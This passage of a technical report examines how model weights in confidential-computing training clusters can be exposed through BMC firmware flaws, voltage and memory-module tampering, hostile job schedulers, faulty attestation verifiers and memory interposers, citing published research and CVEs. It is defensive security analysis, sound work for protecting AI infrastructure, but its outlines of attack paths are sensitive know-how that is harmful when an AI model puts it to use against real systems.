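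An attacker can sometimes use a BMC to tamper remotely with hardware in ways that would otherwise require physical access. In *PMFault* (2023), Chen and Oswald used a Supermicro server's management bus to lower its processor's voltage until it made calculation errors. These errors broke the integrity of SGX, an older Intel technology that protects individual programs. Raising the voltage permanently damaged processors. The server was much older than those that train frontier models, and breaking SGX does not prove that the same method works on a CVM. Still, a tenant could not assume that an attacker needs physical access to change the voltage.

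Attestation would not reveal such an attack, because the firmware and its hashes stay the same while the hardware produces errors. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list countermeasures against deliberately induced hardware faults among Hopper's security features, but give no details. It is unclear whether the management controller on NVIDIA's GPU board can change the GPUs' voltage in confidential mode. If it can, the tenant's protection depends on those countermeasures.

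An attacker can also tamper with memory modules. Each has a small chip that reports the module's capacity to the processor. In *BadRAM* (2025), De Meulemeester and colleagues altered the reported capacity with equipment that cost about $10. This made two addresses refer to the same memory, which let the researchers defeat SEV-SNP and forge its attestation. AMD responded with firmware that checks for false capacities when the server starts, and a tenant can require a firmware version that includes the check.

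The BadRAM attack usually required brief physical access, but Moore found commands in the firmware of two generations of HPE controllers that permanently change a memory module's identity data. The firmware assigns these commands to the lowest ordinary account level, though Moore cautions that he did not test which privileges the devices enforce. If that data includes the module's size and the module has not locked it, an attacker could attempt BadRAM without physical access.

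#### Staying hidden in the BMC

Neither the CVM's attestation report nor the GPU's covers the BMC's firmware. An attacker could therefore replace that firmware and wait for a useful flaw to appear in the GPU or the processor, while every report the tenant receives would still pass verification.

The external root-of-trust chips could provide some of the missing evidence, since they can sign measurements of the firmware they guard. But the operator normally collects these measurements through the management system, so a tenant would need the operator to pass them on, along with proof that they came from the right server.

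The version number a BMC displays is not good evidence of which firmware it is running. *iLOBleed*, malware that researchers found in HPE controllers in 2021, faked a successful firmware upgrade and stayed in place. Reinstalling the host's operating system or replacing its disks did not remove it, because a BMC keeps its firmware on a separate flash chip.

### Flaws in BMC firmware

Several flaws from 2025 and 2026 affect firmware in AI servers or in products from companies that make them:

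| Flaws | Affected systems | Access needed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-54085 | Servers with AMI's MegaRAC firmware | Access to the BMC's management interface, but no account | Full control of the BMC |
| CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198 | Supermicro motherboards | Ability to submit a firmware update, normally as a BMC administrator | Altered firmware passes validation |
| 123 findings from 2026 | BMCs and other management devices from 31 vendors | An account in most cases | Varies, up to full control of the BMC |

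AMI's firmware is widespread, and SecurityWeek lists Dell, HPE, Lenovo and NVIDIA among the companies whose devices use it. Eclypsium confirmed the firmware flaw CVE-2024-54085 on servers including the HPE Cray XD670, which holds eight H100s and is the kind of machine companies use for training. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0 and closely resembles one that AMI patched in 2023.

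When Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025, it knew of no attacks. On June 25, CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalog, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives July 16 as the deadline for federal agencies to apply a fix or stop using the product. CISA's alert does not identify the attackers or their targets, so it is not evidence that anyone has attacked an AI cluster through this flaw.

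The Supermicro flaws also followed an incomplete repair. In January 2025, Supermicro patched a weakness in how its BMCs validated new firmware. Binarly, another firmware security company, then found a way around the patch, according to its chief executive in *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*. Binarly also found a second flaw that allows a similar attack. According to *New Supermicro BMC Flaws Let Malicious Firmware Evade Verification*, an automated news summary from Particle.news, the second flaw can defeat the BMC's root of trust, which should detect altered firmware. If so, any attestation that relied on the root of trust would be unreliable too.

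Moore's findings suggest that many more flaws remain. He and his company, runZero, analyzed 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, using several AI models to help search the code. They confirmed 123 problems, nine of them critical and 14 of high severity. Most could be exploited only with a valid account, but four sequences of flaws in three vendors' software gave an attacker administrator access without one. Moore also charts how far an attacker could get toward the host on seven products, including NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU.

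Moore estimates that the new findings raise the share of management devices that an attacker could easily take over without a password from 2.0% to 22.9% on the public internet, and from 8.3% to 29.2% in a sample of company networks. These figures should not be applied to training clusters, whose operators tend to use newer equipment and isolate it better than ordinary companies do. RunZero also has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells software for finding such devices, but the vendors can check the individual flaws, and Moore has drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors. According to *Lights Out BMC Research*, RunZero will publish the technical details as vendors complete the disclosure process.

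These flaws add little risk for a tenant who distrusts the operator, because the operator already has the administrator's password and can use the BMC without hacking it. They matter more to a tenant who trusts the operator but worries about outside attackers, and to an AI company that runs its own cluster.

BMCs also matter to anyone who rents whole machines. In its 2019 *CloudBorne* research, Eclypsium showed that one customer of a bare-metal cloud service could install malicious BMC firmware that stayed on the server for the next customer. According to Moore, some bare-metal providers now disable the channel that lets the host control the BMC.

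### OpenBMC, Caliptra and other remedies

**OpenBMC** is an open-source operating system for BMCs, so outsiders can read its source code instead of reconstructing it from a firmware image. Moore lists NVIDIA, Dell, Supermicro and the largest cloud companies among its users and expects it to become the standard. The management controllers on NVIDIA's newer GPU boards and rack trays run versions of it. But many other AI servers, including the Cray XD670, still use firmware from AMI or another supplier.

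Open-source code is easier to review but not necessarily safer. In 2021, Google's researchers found a flaw in OpenBMC, with a severity score of 10.0, that gave an attacker administrator access, and runZero lists OpenBMC among the systems affected by its 2026 findings. Manufacturers also add their own code, so a tenant who reads the public version still needs evidence that the server runs it.

**Caliptra** could supply that evidence. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced this open design for a root of trust. A manufacturer builds it into a chip, where it measures the first firmware the chip loads and signs the result with a key that the firmware cannot read. Malware that faked an upgrade on a BMC with Caliptra would also have to produce a matching signed measurement.

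The H100 came out the same year and does not use Caliptra. ASPEED, the main supplier of BMC chips, includes Caliptra in its new AST2700, but many current AI servers contain the older AST2600. Even if every BMC had Caliptra, tenants would learn only which firmware was running, and the approved firmware would still let the operator's administrator cut the power or change a voltage.

**NIST SP 800-193**, a set of US government guidelines from 2018, covers protecting firmware from unauthorized changes, detecting changes that happen anyway, and restoring a good copy. Microchip markets its external root of trust as following the guidelines, and Supermicro advertises many recent motherboards as compliant. Binarly's findings show that a compliant design can still contain coding errors. The guidelines concern unauthorized changes, which normally excludes changes made by the operator.

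**Isolated management networks** are the easiest remedy for operators to apply, and they work with existing servers. Both NVIDIA and runZero recommend them. They would stop an outside attacker from reaching a flaw like CVE-2024-54085 over the internet, but an attacker who got inside could still move from one BMC to another.

Isolation can also fail because of how the BMC is connected. Some BMCs have their own network port, while others share the port of the host's network card. On many servers, a single command switches between the two, so a BMC could end up on the same network as the tenants' traffic without anyone moving a cable. The host and the BMC often also have an internal connection, which a separate network does not remove.

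None of these four measures restricts an operator who uses the BMC's legitimate functions to attack a tenant. Restricting such an operator requires hardware that limits what the BMC can do. Voltage regulators could reject unsafe values, memory modules could ship with their identity data locked, and processors could reject revoked firmware no matter who installs it. A tenant with reliable evidence of these limits would not need to know which firmware the BMC runs in order to keep the weights secret.

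## Job schedulers and cluster orchestration

Even if a tenant has verified every GPU and network card in a cluster, a job scheduler still has to choose the machines for a training run and start the program on them. Many training clusters use Slurm, an open-source scheduler that came from scientific computing and that NVIDIA now maintains. Others use Kubernetes, which Google created to run services in containers (packages that hold a program and the libraries it needs).

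A scheduler, like the fabric manager, can be part of the trusted computing base for confidentiality even if it never handles weights or gradients, because the machines that hold them may execute its commands.

### One job under Slurm and Kubernetes

Suppose an engineer wants to train a model on 128 servers with eight GPUs each. Under Slurm, the job typically starts as follows:

1. The engineer submits a script with the training command and a request for 128 servers. MUNGE, a small authentication service, adds a credential that identifies the engineer.
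2. Slurm's central controller picks 128 free servers and sends the job to a program called slurmd on each of them.
3. slurmd, which has full privileges on its server, starts the command under the engineer's account. The program, the container image and the training data usually come from a shared file system that all the servers mount.
4. Slurm by default copies environment variables from the engineer's session into the job. These often include credentials, such as the password for a storage service.
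5. Slurm gives each of the 1,024 processes a number, the total count and the list of servers. The processes usually contact the first server on the list, exchange addresses and begin the first training step.

Under Kubernetes, the engineer sends a description of the job, called a manifest, to a central API server, which stores it in a database. Kubernetes creates 128 pods from the manifest (a pod is one or more containers that run together on a machine) and assigns each to a server. An agent on the server has the container software download the image, mount the storage and start the program, while the NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects the container to the GPUs. Credentials usually come from the same database, in objects called Secrets. The pods find one another through network names that Kubernetes translates into addresses.

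An operator who controls either system could attack the job at several of these points:

- When the server fetches the program, the operator could substitute an image that trains normally and also uploads the weights. Changing the command line might be enough, for example to send checkpoints to a different address.
- When the processes learn who their peers are, the operator could list one of its own machines as a member. The other members would send it weights and gradients, and it could send false gradients back.
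- The operator could also split the job by giving two groups of 64 servers separate lists. Each group would train its own model on half the intended hardware. This reveals nothing, but it wastes the tenant's money and may produce a worse model.
- Credentials that pass through the scheduler are available to anyone who controls it.
- When the scheduler picks the servers, the operator could place an attacker's virtual machine on the same processor as the tenant's CVM. Some attacks on CVMs work by watching a cache that the two share.

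Running every server as a CVM does not stop most of these attacks. Even if slurmd runs inside the CVM and passes attestation, a hostile controller could command it to copy the weights. The tenant has to protect the controller too, or make the software in the CVM reject harmful commands.

### Putting the control plane inside attested machines

Constellation, a version of Kubernetes that the German company Edgeless Systems released in September 2022, ran the whole cluster inside CVMs, including the API server and scheduler. Edgeless Systems (2022) wanted customers to be able to run it safely on compromised infrastructure, with no access for even the cloud provider's most privileged staff. According to Edgeless Systems' *Microservices*, a cluster forms in these steps:

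1. The first machine boots from Constellation's operating system image. A program called the Bootstrapper downloads and verifies the Kubernetes components, then looks for an existing cluster. If it finds none, it waits for a request to create one.
2. Each later machine boots the same way and contacts the JoinService, which runs on the machines that control the cluster.
3. The new machine presents a certificate and attestation evidence over an attested version of TLS, and the JoinService verifies both.
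4. If they pass, the JoinService sends the machine an encryption key for its disk and a token that admits it to Kubernetes.

The operator can no longer issue commands through the scheduler or read the Secrets, because both are inside the tenant's CVMs. A machine with altered software fails attestation and never gets a token.

This approach makes the trusted computing base much larger, adding the API server, the database, the scheduler and the agents on every machine. It also adds the tenant's administrators, because the hardware measures the operating system image but cannot check the jobs that an administrator starts later. Someone who steals an administrator's credentials can read everything in the cluster without defeating any CVM. The approach is also useless if the operator administers Kubernetes on the tenant's behalf, as many cloud providers do.

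Attestation does not show who started a machine. The operator can boot any number of genuine copies of the image on hardware it chooses, and the JoinService will accept them if their evidence passes. This is harmless if every CVM works as intended. But if one server has old firmware with a flaw like BadRAM, the operator can boot the image there, let the CVM join, and then break into it. The join policy therefore also needs to require minimum firmware versions.

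A tenant could build the same arrangement with Slurm by running the controller, MUNGE and slurmd in its own CVMs. MUNGE requires every machine in the cluster to hold the same secret key, so the tenant could control which machines join by releasing the key only to CVMs that pass attestation. Slurm does not check attestation itself, so the tenant would have to write and maintain that check.

Edgeless Systems no longer maintains *Constellation* and has moved development to a product called Contrast, according to a notice that has been in the project's code repository since at least January 2026. Red Hat offers a developer preview of a similar approach, "confidential clusters" on Microsoft Azure, in which every machine must pass verification before the cluster trusts it. Red Hat recommends confidential clusters when the boundary has to include the cluster's own infrastructure, and a separate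 product when only particular workloads are sensitive.

### Leaving the control plane untrusted

That separate product builds on Confidential Containers, an open-source project whose designers assume the Kubernetes control plane is hostile, according to *Automating Confidential Containers (CoCo) infrastructure with Kyverno* (2026) from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes. Each pod runs in its own CVM. The operator's Kubernetes still picks the server and requests the containers, but software inside the CVM checks each request against the tenant's policy.

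The project adapted Kata Containers, an older system that puts each pod in a small virtual machine to protect the host from the pod. Kata's designers trusted the host, so an agent inside the virtual machine carried out the host's orders. CNCF TAG Security's *Confidential Containers Self-assessment* identifies the interface between this agent and the host as the main place where requests cross into the protected area. Contrast, Edgeless Systems' current product, uses the same agent. Edgeless Systems' *Policies* gives the procedure, which in outline is:

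1. On a computer that the tenant trusts, a tool reads the manifest and writes a policy. The policy lists each container's exact image, command line and permitted environment variables.
2. The tool attaches the policy to the pod's description. The tenant gives a list of acceptable policy hashes to the Coordinator, an attested service that decides which pods may take part.
3. Kubernetes picks a server, and the host starts a CVM there with the policy's hash as a launch setting. The processor includes this setting in the attestation report.
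4. Software in the CVM hashes the policy it received and compares the result with the launch setting. If they match, the agent enforces the policy from then on.
5. The CVM sends its attestation report to the Coordinator. If the hash is on the tenant's list, the Coordinator issues a certificate that the pod uses to communicate with the others.

If a host alters the policy but keeps the original hash, the check inside the CVM fails, and if it supplies the new hash, the Coordinator refuses the certificate. The host therefore cannot swap the image, nor can it add an ordinary machine as a false member. The policy also prevents the host from starting extra programs in a container or sending keyboard input to the container.

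Edgeless Systems lists several things the policy does not check, including some that matter for training. The host can start containers in any order or omit them. If a tenant relies on a separate container to encrypt network traffic, the training program must refuse to run without it. The host can also omit environment variables, which might leave the program with an unsafe default. Storage other than the container's root volume has no integrity check, so the host could change the learning rate in a mounted configuration file or alter the training data. The tenant's program would have to verify those files itself.

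Contrast generates policies only for Kubernetes' built-in kinds of job and ignores the rest. Teams often describe distributed training with add-on kinds that start the right number of pods and give each an index. A tenant who uses an add-on kind would have to translate the job into a built-in kind or write the policy some other way.

Certificates also do not fully prevent the operator from splitting a job. Two copies of the same pod have the same policy hash, so both can pass the Coordinator's check. The operator could start the whole job twice from one checkpoint, or divide it, unless the tenant's software also checks how many members exist and which position each one holds.

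#### Who writes the policy

With a measured policy, the tenant has to trust whoever writes the policy instead of the scheduler. Edgeless Systems warns that the tenant must generate the policy in a trusted environment, because someone who alters it or the manifest at that stage could compromise the whole deployment. Attestation would still succeed, but it would confirm that every machine enforces the attacker's version of the rules.

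These policies are tedious to write, so organizations try to automate the work. CNCF describes how platform teams can use Kyverno, a tool that applies rules to Kubernetes manifests, to fill in details that application teams tend to get wrong. This is sensible when a company runs its own cluster. In a rented cluster, however, the platform team may work for the operator, so the tenant has to review the finished policy before accepting its hash.

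Default settings can cause the same problem. Red Hat's *Implement 'Secure by Default' Kata Agent Policy for all CoCo Deployments* describes a project to change the default policy from permissive to restrictive. A CVM with a permissive policy can pass hardware attestation even though its agent accepts requests that a tenant would want it to refuse. The tenant has to check both the signature and the policy in the evidence.

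#### What the operator can still see

Neither approach hides the size of a job. The operator knows how many servers the tenant uses, when they start and stop, and how much traffic passes between them. AI companies often keep secret how much computation went into a model, but the operator can make a fair estimate by multiplying the number of GPUs by the length of the run.

Confidential Containers reveals more because the manifest passes through the operator's control plane, where the operator can read the image names and command lines. Anyone with permission to view pod descriptions can also read the policy, and Edgeless Systems cautions that it may contain passwords if the manifest takes environment variables from Kubernetes Secrets. Tenants should instead deliver credentials through a key-release service after attestation.

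Under either approach, the operator can also stop the job at any time, leave a pod waiting forever, or give the tenant only 127 of the 128 servers it needs.

A third design puts several pods in one CVM and attests each separately. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* presents such a system for Intel TDX. The system includes the hash of a pod's description in hardware-signed evidence, and it permanently switches the machine from a setup mode to a secure mode before use. Sharing a CVM avoids the memory and processing overhead of a separate virtual machine for each pod, which helps with small services. A training pod usually fills a whole server, so sharing would save little.

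### Why membership is harder in training than in serving

A service that answers users' questions runs many independent copies of a model. If a server fails, the service loses one copy and can start another without disturbing the rest. In a training run, where every machine waits for the others, a failure normally stops the whole group until a replacement machine joins.

Failures often interrupt large training runs. During 54 days of training Llama 3 in 2024, on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate per GPU, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour. In 2025, ByteDance reported that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on productive training. It achieved this partly by keeping spare machines ready and replacing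 suspect ones quickly, sometimes before engineers knew which machine was at fault.

Nobody can review each replacement by hand at that pace. Software has to make the following decisions, and the tenant has to trust whatever makes them:

1. **Has the old machine really gone?** The operator may report a failure while the old CVM keeps running. If its credentials still work, the run has an extra member.
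2. **Is the new machine acceptable?** It needs fresh attestation of its CVM and GPUs, with current firmware. A spare that passed a check last week may have changed since.
3. **Which position does it take?** The new machine should replace one particular member and should not increase the total.
4. **Do all the members have the same list?** If not, the operator could divide them into two groups that each believe they are complete.

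The tenant could give these decisions to a coordinator in its own CVM, leaving the operator's scheduler only to propose machines. Each time the membership changed, the coordinator would sign a new numbered list of members and distribute new keys, and members would reject traffic from any machine not on the latest list.

This coordinator would also need protection from rollback, because a host could restart it with an old copy of its disk that still lists a removed machine as a member. As with training checkpoints, the tenant can guard against this by storing the number of the latest membership list out of the operator's reach. New keys don't protect anything the removed machine has already received, and it may still hold a copy of the weights.

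The operator can force a decision about admitting a replacement server at any time by cutting power to a running one, and it chooses which spare to offer. If the tenant's rules accept even one firmware version with an exploitable flaw, the operator can keep causing "failures" until a machine running that version joins. A single compromised machine could then collect all the weights if training uses fully sharded data parallelism, a common method in which each GPU stores only part of the model but receives the other parts in turn at every step.

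Serving copies also receive the weights, so their admission checks must be as strict as those for training members. A compromised training member can corrupt the model through its gradients, whereas a serving copy can corrupt only its own answers.

Confidential mode can also make recovery slower. Yin and Wang found that standard software took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model into a confidential B300, mainly because it used the encrypted path between the CVM and the GPU inefficiently. Their improved loader took 8.4 seconds. With a failure every three hours, a 287-second reload would take up nearly 3% of a run, and the faster one less than 0.1%. These figures are for serving software, and a training checkpoint can be several times larger than the weights because it contains additional data. Activating an NVSwitch partition on the replacement server, if needed, would add a little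 more time.

### Vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026

A CVM's protection against a flaw in this software depends mainly on whether the flawed program runs inside or outside the CVM. The tenant already assumes that the host is hostile, so an attacker who takes over a program on the host gains no power that the tenant hadn't already assumed. The CVM gives no protection against a flaw in a program that runs inside it and can access the tenant's data. The table applies this reasoning to the main recent flaws, assuming the tenant keeps its keys out of the operator's control plane.

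| Flaw | If the flawed program runs outside the tenant's CVMs | If it runs inside them |
|---|---|---|
| MUNGE key leak (CVE-2026-25506) | Contained, but the attacker can cancel jobs | Not contained: the attacker can act as any user |
| Slurm file copying (CVE-2026-65107) | Contained | Not contained between users of the same machines |
| Slurm accounting (CVE-2025-43904, CVE-2026-65140) | Contained, but the attacker can interfere with jobs | Not contained: the attacker gains administrator rights |
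| Kubernetes ingress-nginx (CVE-2026-3288, CVE-2026-4342) | Contained | Not contained: the attacker can read the cluster's Secrets |
| Kubernetes storage drivers (CVE-2026-3864, CVE-2026-3865) | Encrypted data stays secret, but the attacker can delete it | The same |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2025-23266, CVE-2026-24260) | Contained | The attacker may reach every container in that CVM |

The first column applies only if the software in the CVM does not accept commands from the flawed program. A CVM that runs slurmd under the operator's controller does not meet this condition, so it belongs in the second column.

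#### Slurm and MUNGE

The MUNGE flaw was serious because so much depends on one secret key. Dunlap (2026), who maintains MUNGE, explains in *CVE-2026-25506* that a user with an account on a machine could send MUNGE a malformed message and extract part of the key. The user could then forge credentials for anyone. The flaw affected every version from 0.5 to 0.5.17. Dunlap knew of no attacks.

Wickberg, who directs Slurm's development at NVIDIA, advised sites to treat the flaw as if it gave any user full control of a machine. Installing the fix prevents new leaks, but a stolen key keeps working until the site replaces it. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing among research institutions, recommended new keys for all systems as a precaution. Wickberg advised against replacing keys at sites that installed the fix promptly, because Slurm cannot safely change the key while the cluster is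 running. A site in the middle of a months-long training run would have to either stop the run or accept the risk that the old key had leaked. Slurm's built-in alternative to MUNGE did not have the flaw, but sites cannot safely switch to it while jobs are running either.

In September 2026, Wickberg's *Slurm versions 26.05.4, 25.11.8, and 25.05.9 are now available* listed fixes for several flaws. The best documented is in sbcast, a tool that copies files to every machine in a job. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-65107*, a user could alter the list of groups sent with a file and so write to locations they shouldn't have access to. Another flaw let someone with Slurm's "operator" role alter administrators' accounts through the accounting database. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-43904* (2026) describes an earlier flaw of the same type, through which a coordinator, who manages a group's accounts, could promote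 a user to administrator. Ubuntu rates its severity at only 4.2 out of 10, but the flaw is more serious than that score suggests in a cluster where administrators can direct every machine.

The September fixes also disrupted running jobs. UC Davis HPC's *Emergency Slurm update September 2nd* (2026) announced that the university would block jobs that overlapped with the update and might cancel those already running. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) report that Google patched the default machine images for its Cluster Director service on August 27, but only those with version 580 of NVIDIA's driver. Images with version 570 will not receive the patch, so customers who use them must change GPU drivers to get a patched scheduler.

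#### Kubernetes and its add-ons

Most of the recent entries in Kubernetes' *Official CVE Feed* concern add-ons. Several affect ingress-nginx, which directs outside web traffic to services in a cluster. Kubernetes gives two of the 2026 flaws a score of 8.8 and notes that, in a default installation, the add-on can read every Secret in the cluster. An attacker who could create or edit the add-on's routing rules could therefore obtain all of them. In a cluster like Constellation, the add-on would run inside the protected area and could leak the Secrets even if every CVM worked correctly. A training cluster may not need ingress-nginx, and removing it would be the simplest fix.

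The storage flaws affect the drivers for two common types of network file system. A user with permission to define storage volumes could make a driver delete or modify directories that belong to others. Encryption would keep checkpoints secret, but the tenant would need a copy elsewhere to recover them.

Other flaws concern the allocation of GPUs. The feed lists CVE-2025-4563, which let a server bypass authorization checks in the system Kubernetes uses to assign devices to pods. A CVM should contain this flaw, because a GPU still has to pass attestation before the tenant's software uses it. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050649* (2026) reports two medium-severity flaws in NVIDIA's KAI Scheduler, an add-on that shares GPUs among Kubernetes jobs. One let a user tamper with data by referring to pods in another group's part of the cluster, and the other was a missing authentication check. If the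 control plane is treated as untrusted, the KAI flaws might expose information about jobs or disrupt them, but they should not expose weights in a CVM.

#### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit

The container toolkit runs with high privileges on the host to connect containers to GPUs. In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, with a severity score of 9.0, that let a malicious container image take full control of the host. On a shared server, the attacker could then steal other customers' data and models. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists another flaw in the toolkit, with a severity score of 8.5, that might let an attacker run code and gain privileges. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* attributes this flaw to a gap between checking a resource and using it, and lists 1.19.1 as the fixed version.

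Wiz, a cloud security company, concludes that containers alone are too weak to separate customers and recommends adding a stronger barrier such as virtualization. Giving each customer an ordinary virtual machine, with the toolkit running inside it, would have confined the 2025 attack to the attacker's own machine. If the toolkit ran on the host and the attacker took over the host, CVMs would still protect the other customers. Neither kind of virtual machine would help a customer whose own training image contained the malicious code, because that code could access the weights without escaping the container.

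## Vendor signing keys, verification services and key release

A tenant can check a CVM, a GPU or a network card only by comparing signed evidence with information from the vendor. The vendor provides a root certificate for checking signatures, reference values that identify the firmware it approves, and a revocation service that lists the certificates it has withdrawn. A verifier checks the evidence against all three, and if the machine passes, a key-release service sends it the key that decrypts the weights.

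The number of vendor signing keys, verification services and key release services hardly grows with the cluster. A run on 100,000 GPUs depends on the same NVIDIA root certificate as a job on one GPU. An attacker who steals the private key behind that certificate can fake attestation evidence for any number of GPUs, whereas taking over a network card threatens mainly the traffic of one server.

| Component | What someone who controls it could do |
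|---|---|
| Private key behind the vendor's root certificate | Certify an ordinary program as a genuine GPU or processor |
| Firmware signing key | Make every device of a model accept altered firmware |
| Reference-value service | Approve altered or outdated firmware |
| Revocation service | Report a withdrawn certificate as valid, or block new checks by going offline |
| Verifier | Pass a machine that should fail |
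| Key-release service | Give the key to anyone |

A thief with only the firmware signing key might still fail attestation, because the device hashes its firmware and the hash of altered firmware would not match a reference value. The thief would also need to forge reference values, or get altered code into the part of the device that takes the measurements. Vendors therefore have good reason to let different people control the firmware signing key and the key that signs reference values.

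A faulty signature check can do as much damage as a stolen key. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google disclosed in February 2025 that AMD's processors used an insecure hash to check microcode signatures. An attacker could load malicious microcode on a machine running SEV-SNP without obtaining AMD's key.

### How a verifier checks one GPU

Gu and colleagues traced the full check of an H100. It starts from a secret that NVIDIA burns into each GPU during manufacturing, called the Device Identity Key. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its early firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, which signs its reports. The verifier, running in the CVM, then proceeds as follows:

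1. It collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies one for the attestation key and one for its own identity. NVIDIA's driver supplies the other three, which cover the facility that provisioned the GPU, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root.
2. It discards the root certificate from the driver and uses its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false root.
3. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks NVIDIA's revocation service about the status of each certificate.
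4. It requests the attestation report and checks the signature. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a firmware component or a setting, and identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's boot firmware.
5. It downloads NVIDIA's reference files for those two versions. Each file has its own signature and certificate chain, which the verifier again checks against a local root.
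6. It compares each record with the values that the reference files allow. A single mismatch fails the GPU.
7. If everything matches, the tenant can switch the GPU to its ready state and start work.

For the 1,024-GPU job in the Slurm example, step 3 alone could produce 5,120 status requests. Caching the responses reduces the load, especially since many GPUs share the upper certificates, but the verifier may then miss a recent revocation.

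The operator also controls the network between the CVM and NVIDIA, so it can block the requests. It can't forge a signed answer, but some software treats a missing answer as a pass. A careful tenant would configure the verifier to fail the GPU in that case, though an outage at NVIDIA could then prevent replacement servers from joining a run.

### What a match proves

If the check succeeds, the tenant knows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU signed the report and that its measured firmware and settings have values NVIDIA approved. Matching a reference value does not show that the firmware is free of flaws or hidden functions. If someone inside NVIDIA put a back door in an official release, every GPU running it would still pass.

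Correctly signed code can still contain ordinary mistakes, as Intel's TDX module did. Besides the migration flaw, Swidowski and colleagues found that a malicious CVM could potentially read the module's secret memory one bit at a time. The attack exploits speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions early based on a guess about what comes next. Every copy of the affected module had a valid Intel signature and the correct hash.

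After such a discovery, the vendor has to change what counts as acceptable. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* calls this process TCB Recovery. Intel adds the latest signed components to the trusted computing base, and everyone involved has to deploy them before tenants can rely on attestation to tell updated machines from old ones. A tenant midway through a training run then has to choose between stopping, moving to updated servers, and accepting evidence it would have rejected at the start.

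### Who runs the verifier

NVIDIA offers a cloud verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, together with the reference-value and revocation services. A tenant sends it the GPU's evidence and receives a signed token with the result. This is convenient, but the tenant, who already depends on NVIDIA for the hardware, now also depends on an online service, the staff who run it and the key that signs its tokens. Someone who stole that key could issue a passing token for an ordinary computer, and perfect GPU firmware would not prevent this.

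An operator could run the verifier for the tenant, but if the operator is the adversary, the tenant cannot trust the operator's statement that the machines passed. The verifier would have to run in its own CVM, with software that the tenant could measure, and the tenant would still need to verify that CVM independently.

The tenant can also run the verification itself with NVIDIA's Local GPU Verifier, which removes the cloud verifier and its tokens from the trusted base. NVIDIA's reference values remain in the trusted base, but the tenant could download the files once, keep approved copies and reject any other version. That would also prevent NVIDIA's service from later supplying a special reference file to one customer.

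The choice is more complicated when the processor and GPU come from different companies. Intel describes the problem as needing attestation from two separate services, and offers a joint solution with NVIDIA. According to Intel's documentation, its Trust Authority service verifies the TDX evidence itself but forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's cloud verifier. It then checks the certificate on NVIDIA's token and includes the token in its own response. The tenant makes one request but still has to trust both companies' verifiers, and only NVIDIA's evaluates the GPU evidence.

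The combined check also collects evidence from the GPU and the CVM independently. As with a rack's reports, the operator could relay evidence from a genuine GPU in another building, so the tenant needs proof that this particular GPU shares keys with this particular CVM.

#### What rack-level evidence changes

Nertney and Gilson plan to extend NVIDIA's attestation from single GPUs to whole Vera Rubin racks. They also plan to support "out-of-band" attestation, which collects evidence without going through the machine's main operating system. This evidence could cover switches and controllers that a CVM cannot reach, but the operator would normally deliver it, so the tenant would again need proof of which rack it came from.

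Checking the rack's evidence also requires a policy that defines which combinations of GPUs, processors and switches are acceptable. Nertney and Gilson list gaps in the standards for such policies as one of the industry's problems. If NVIDIA's service turned dozens of reports into a single "pass", tenants would be trusting NVIDIA's judgment about the combination as well as its reference values.

For its bare-metal mode, NVIDIA assigns verification to the model's owner, who runs the environment and keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. The owner doesn't have to trust an operator's verifier, but still has to get certificates and reference values from the vendors.

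### Releasing the keys

After verification, a key-release service encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only the approved CVM can decrypt it. The service probably deserves more protection than any single machine in the cluster, because someone who controls it can decrypt the stored weights without breaking any hardware protections. Running it in the operator's cloud account, where the operator's administrators control it, would remove much of the protection that attestation provides.

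*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. Gu and colleagues describe a different order for the H100. The driver and the GPU agree on a master secret during startup, and the tenant switches the GPU to its ready state after checking the attestation report. In their account, software in the CVM decides whether to enable the GPU, so a CVM with altered software could skip the check and use the GPU anyway. The key-release service therefore has to verify the CVM's measurement before it can rely on anything the CVM reports about its GPUs.

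For a training run, the service needs a stricter policy than "genuine and unmodified". It could require minimum firmware versions, the approved software image, a specified GPU mode and a place for the machine on the membership list. Changes to the policy should require approval from at least two people, since a single administrator could otherwise let a vulnerable machine join by lowering the minimum firmware version.

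Nobody can take back a key after its release, but using a new key for each checkpoint limits what an old one can open.

The run can also stop if the key-release service goes offline. Extra copies make the service more reliable, but every copy can release the same keys, so each one gives attackers another target.

### How a $1,000 device defeated Intel's attestation

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that place a small device, an interposer, between a server's memory modules and their slots. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the passive method, which only observes memory traffic, to DDR5, the type in current servers. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the TEE.fail team built theirs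 from secondhand parts for less than $1,000, using tweezers and a soldering iron.

The attack works because current server processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext every time. An observer can match repeated ciphertexts to a small set of known values and work out a secret from the order in which a program uses those values. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption on every write but supported only 512 MB of protected memory. Intel gave up this variation to support a terabyte.

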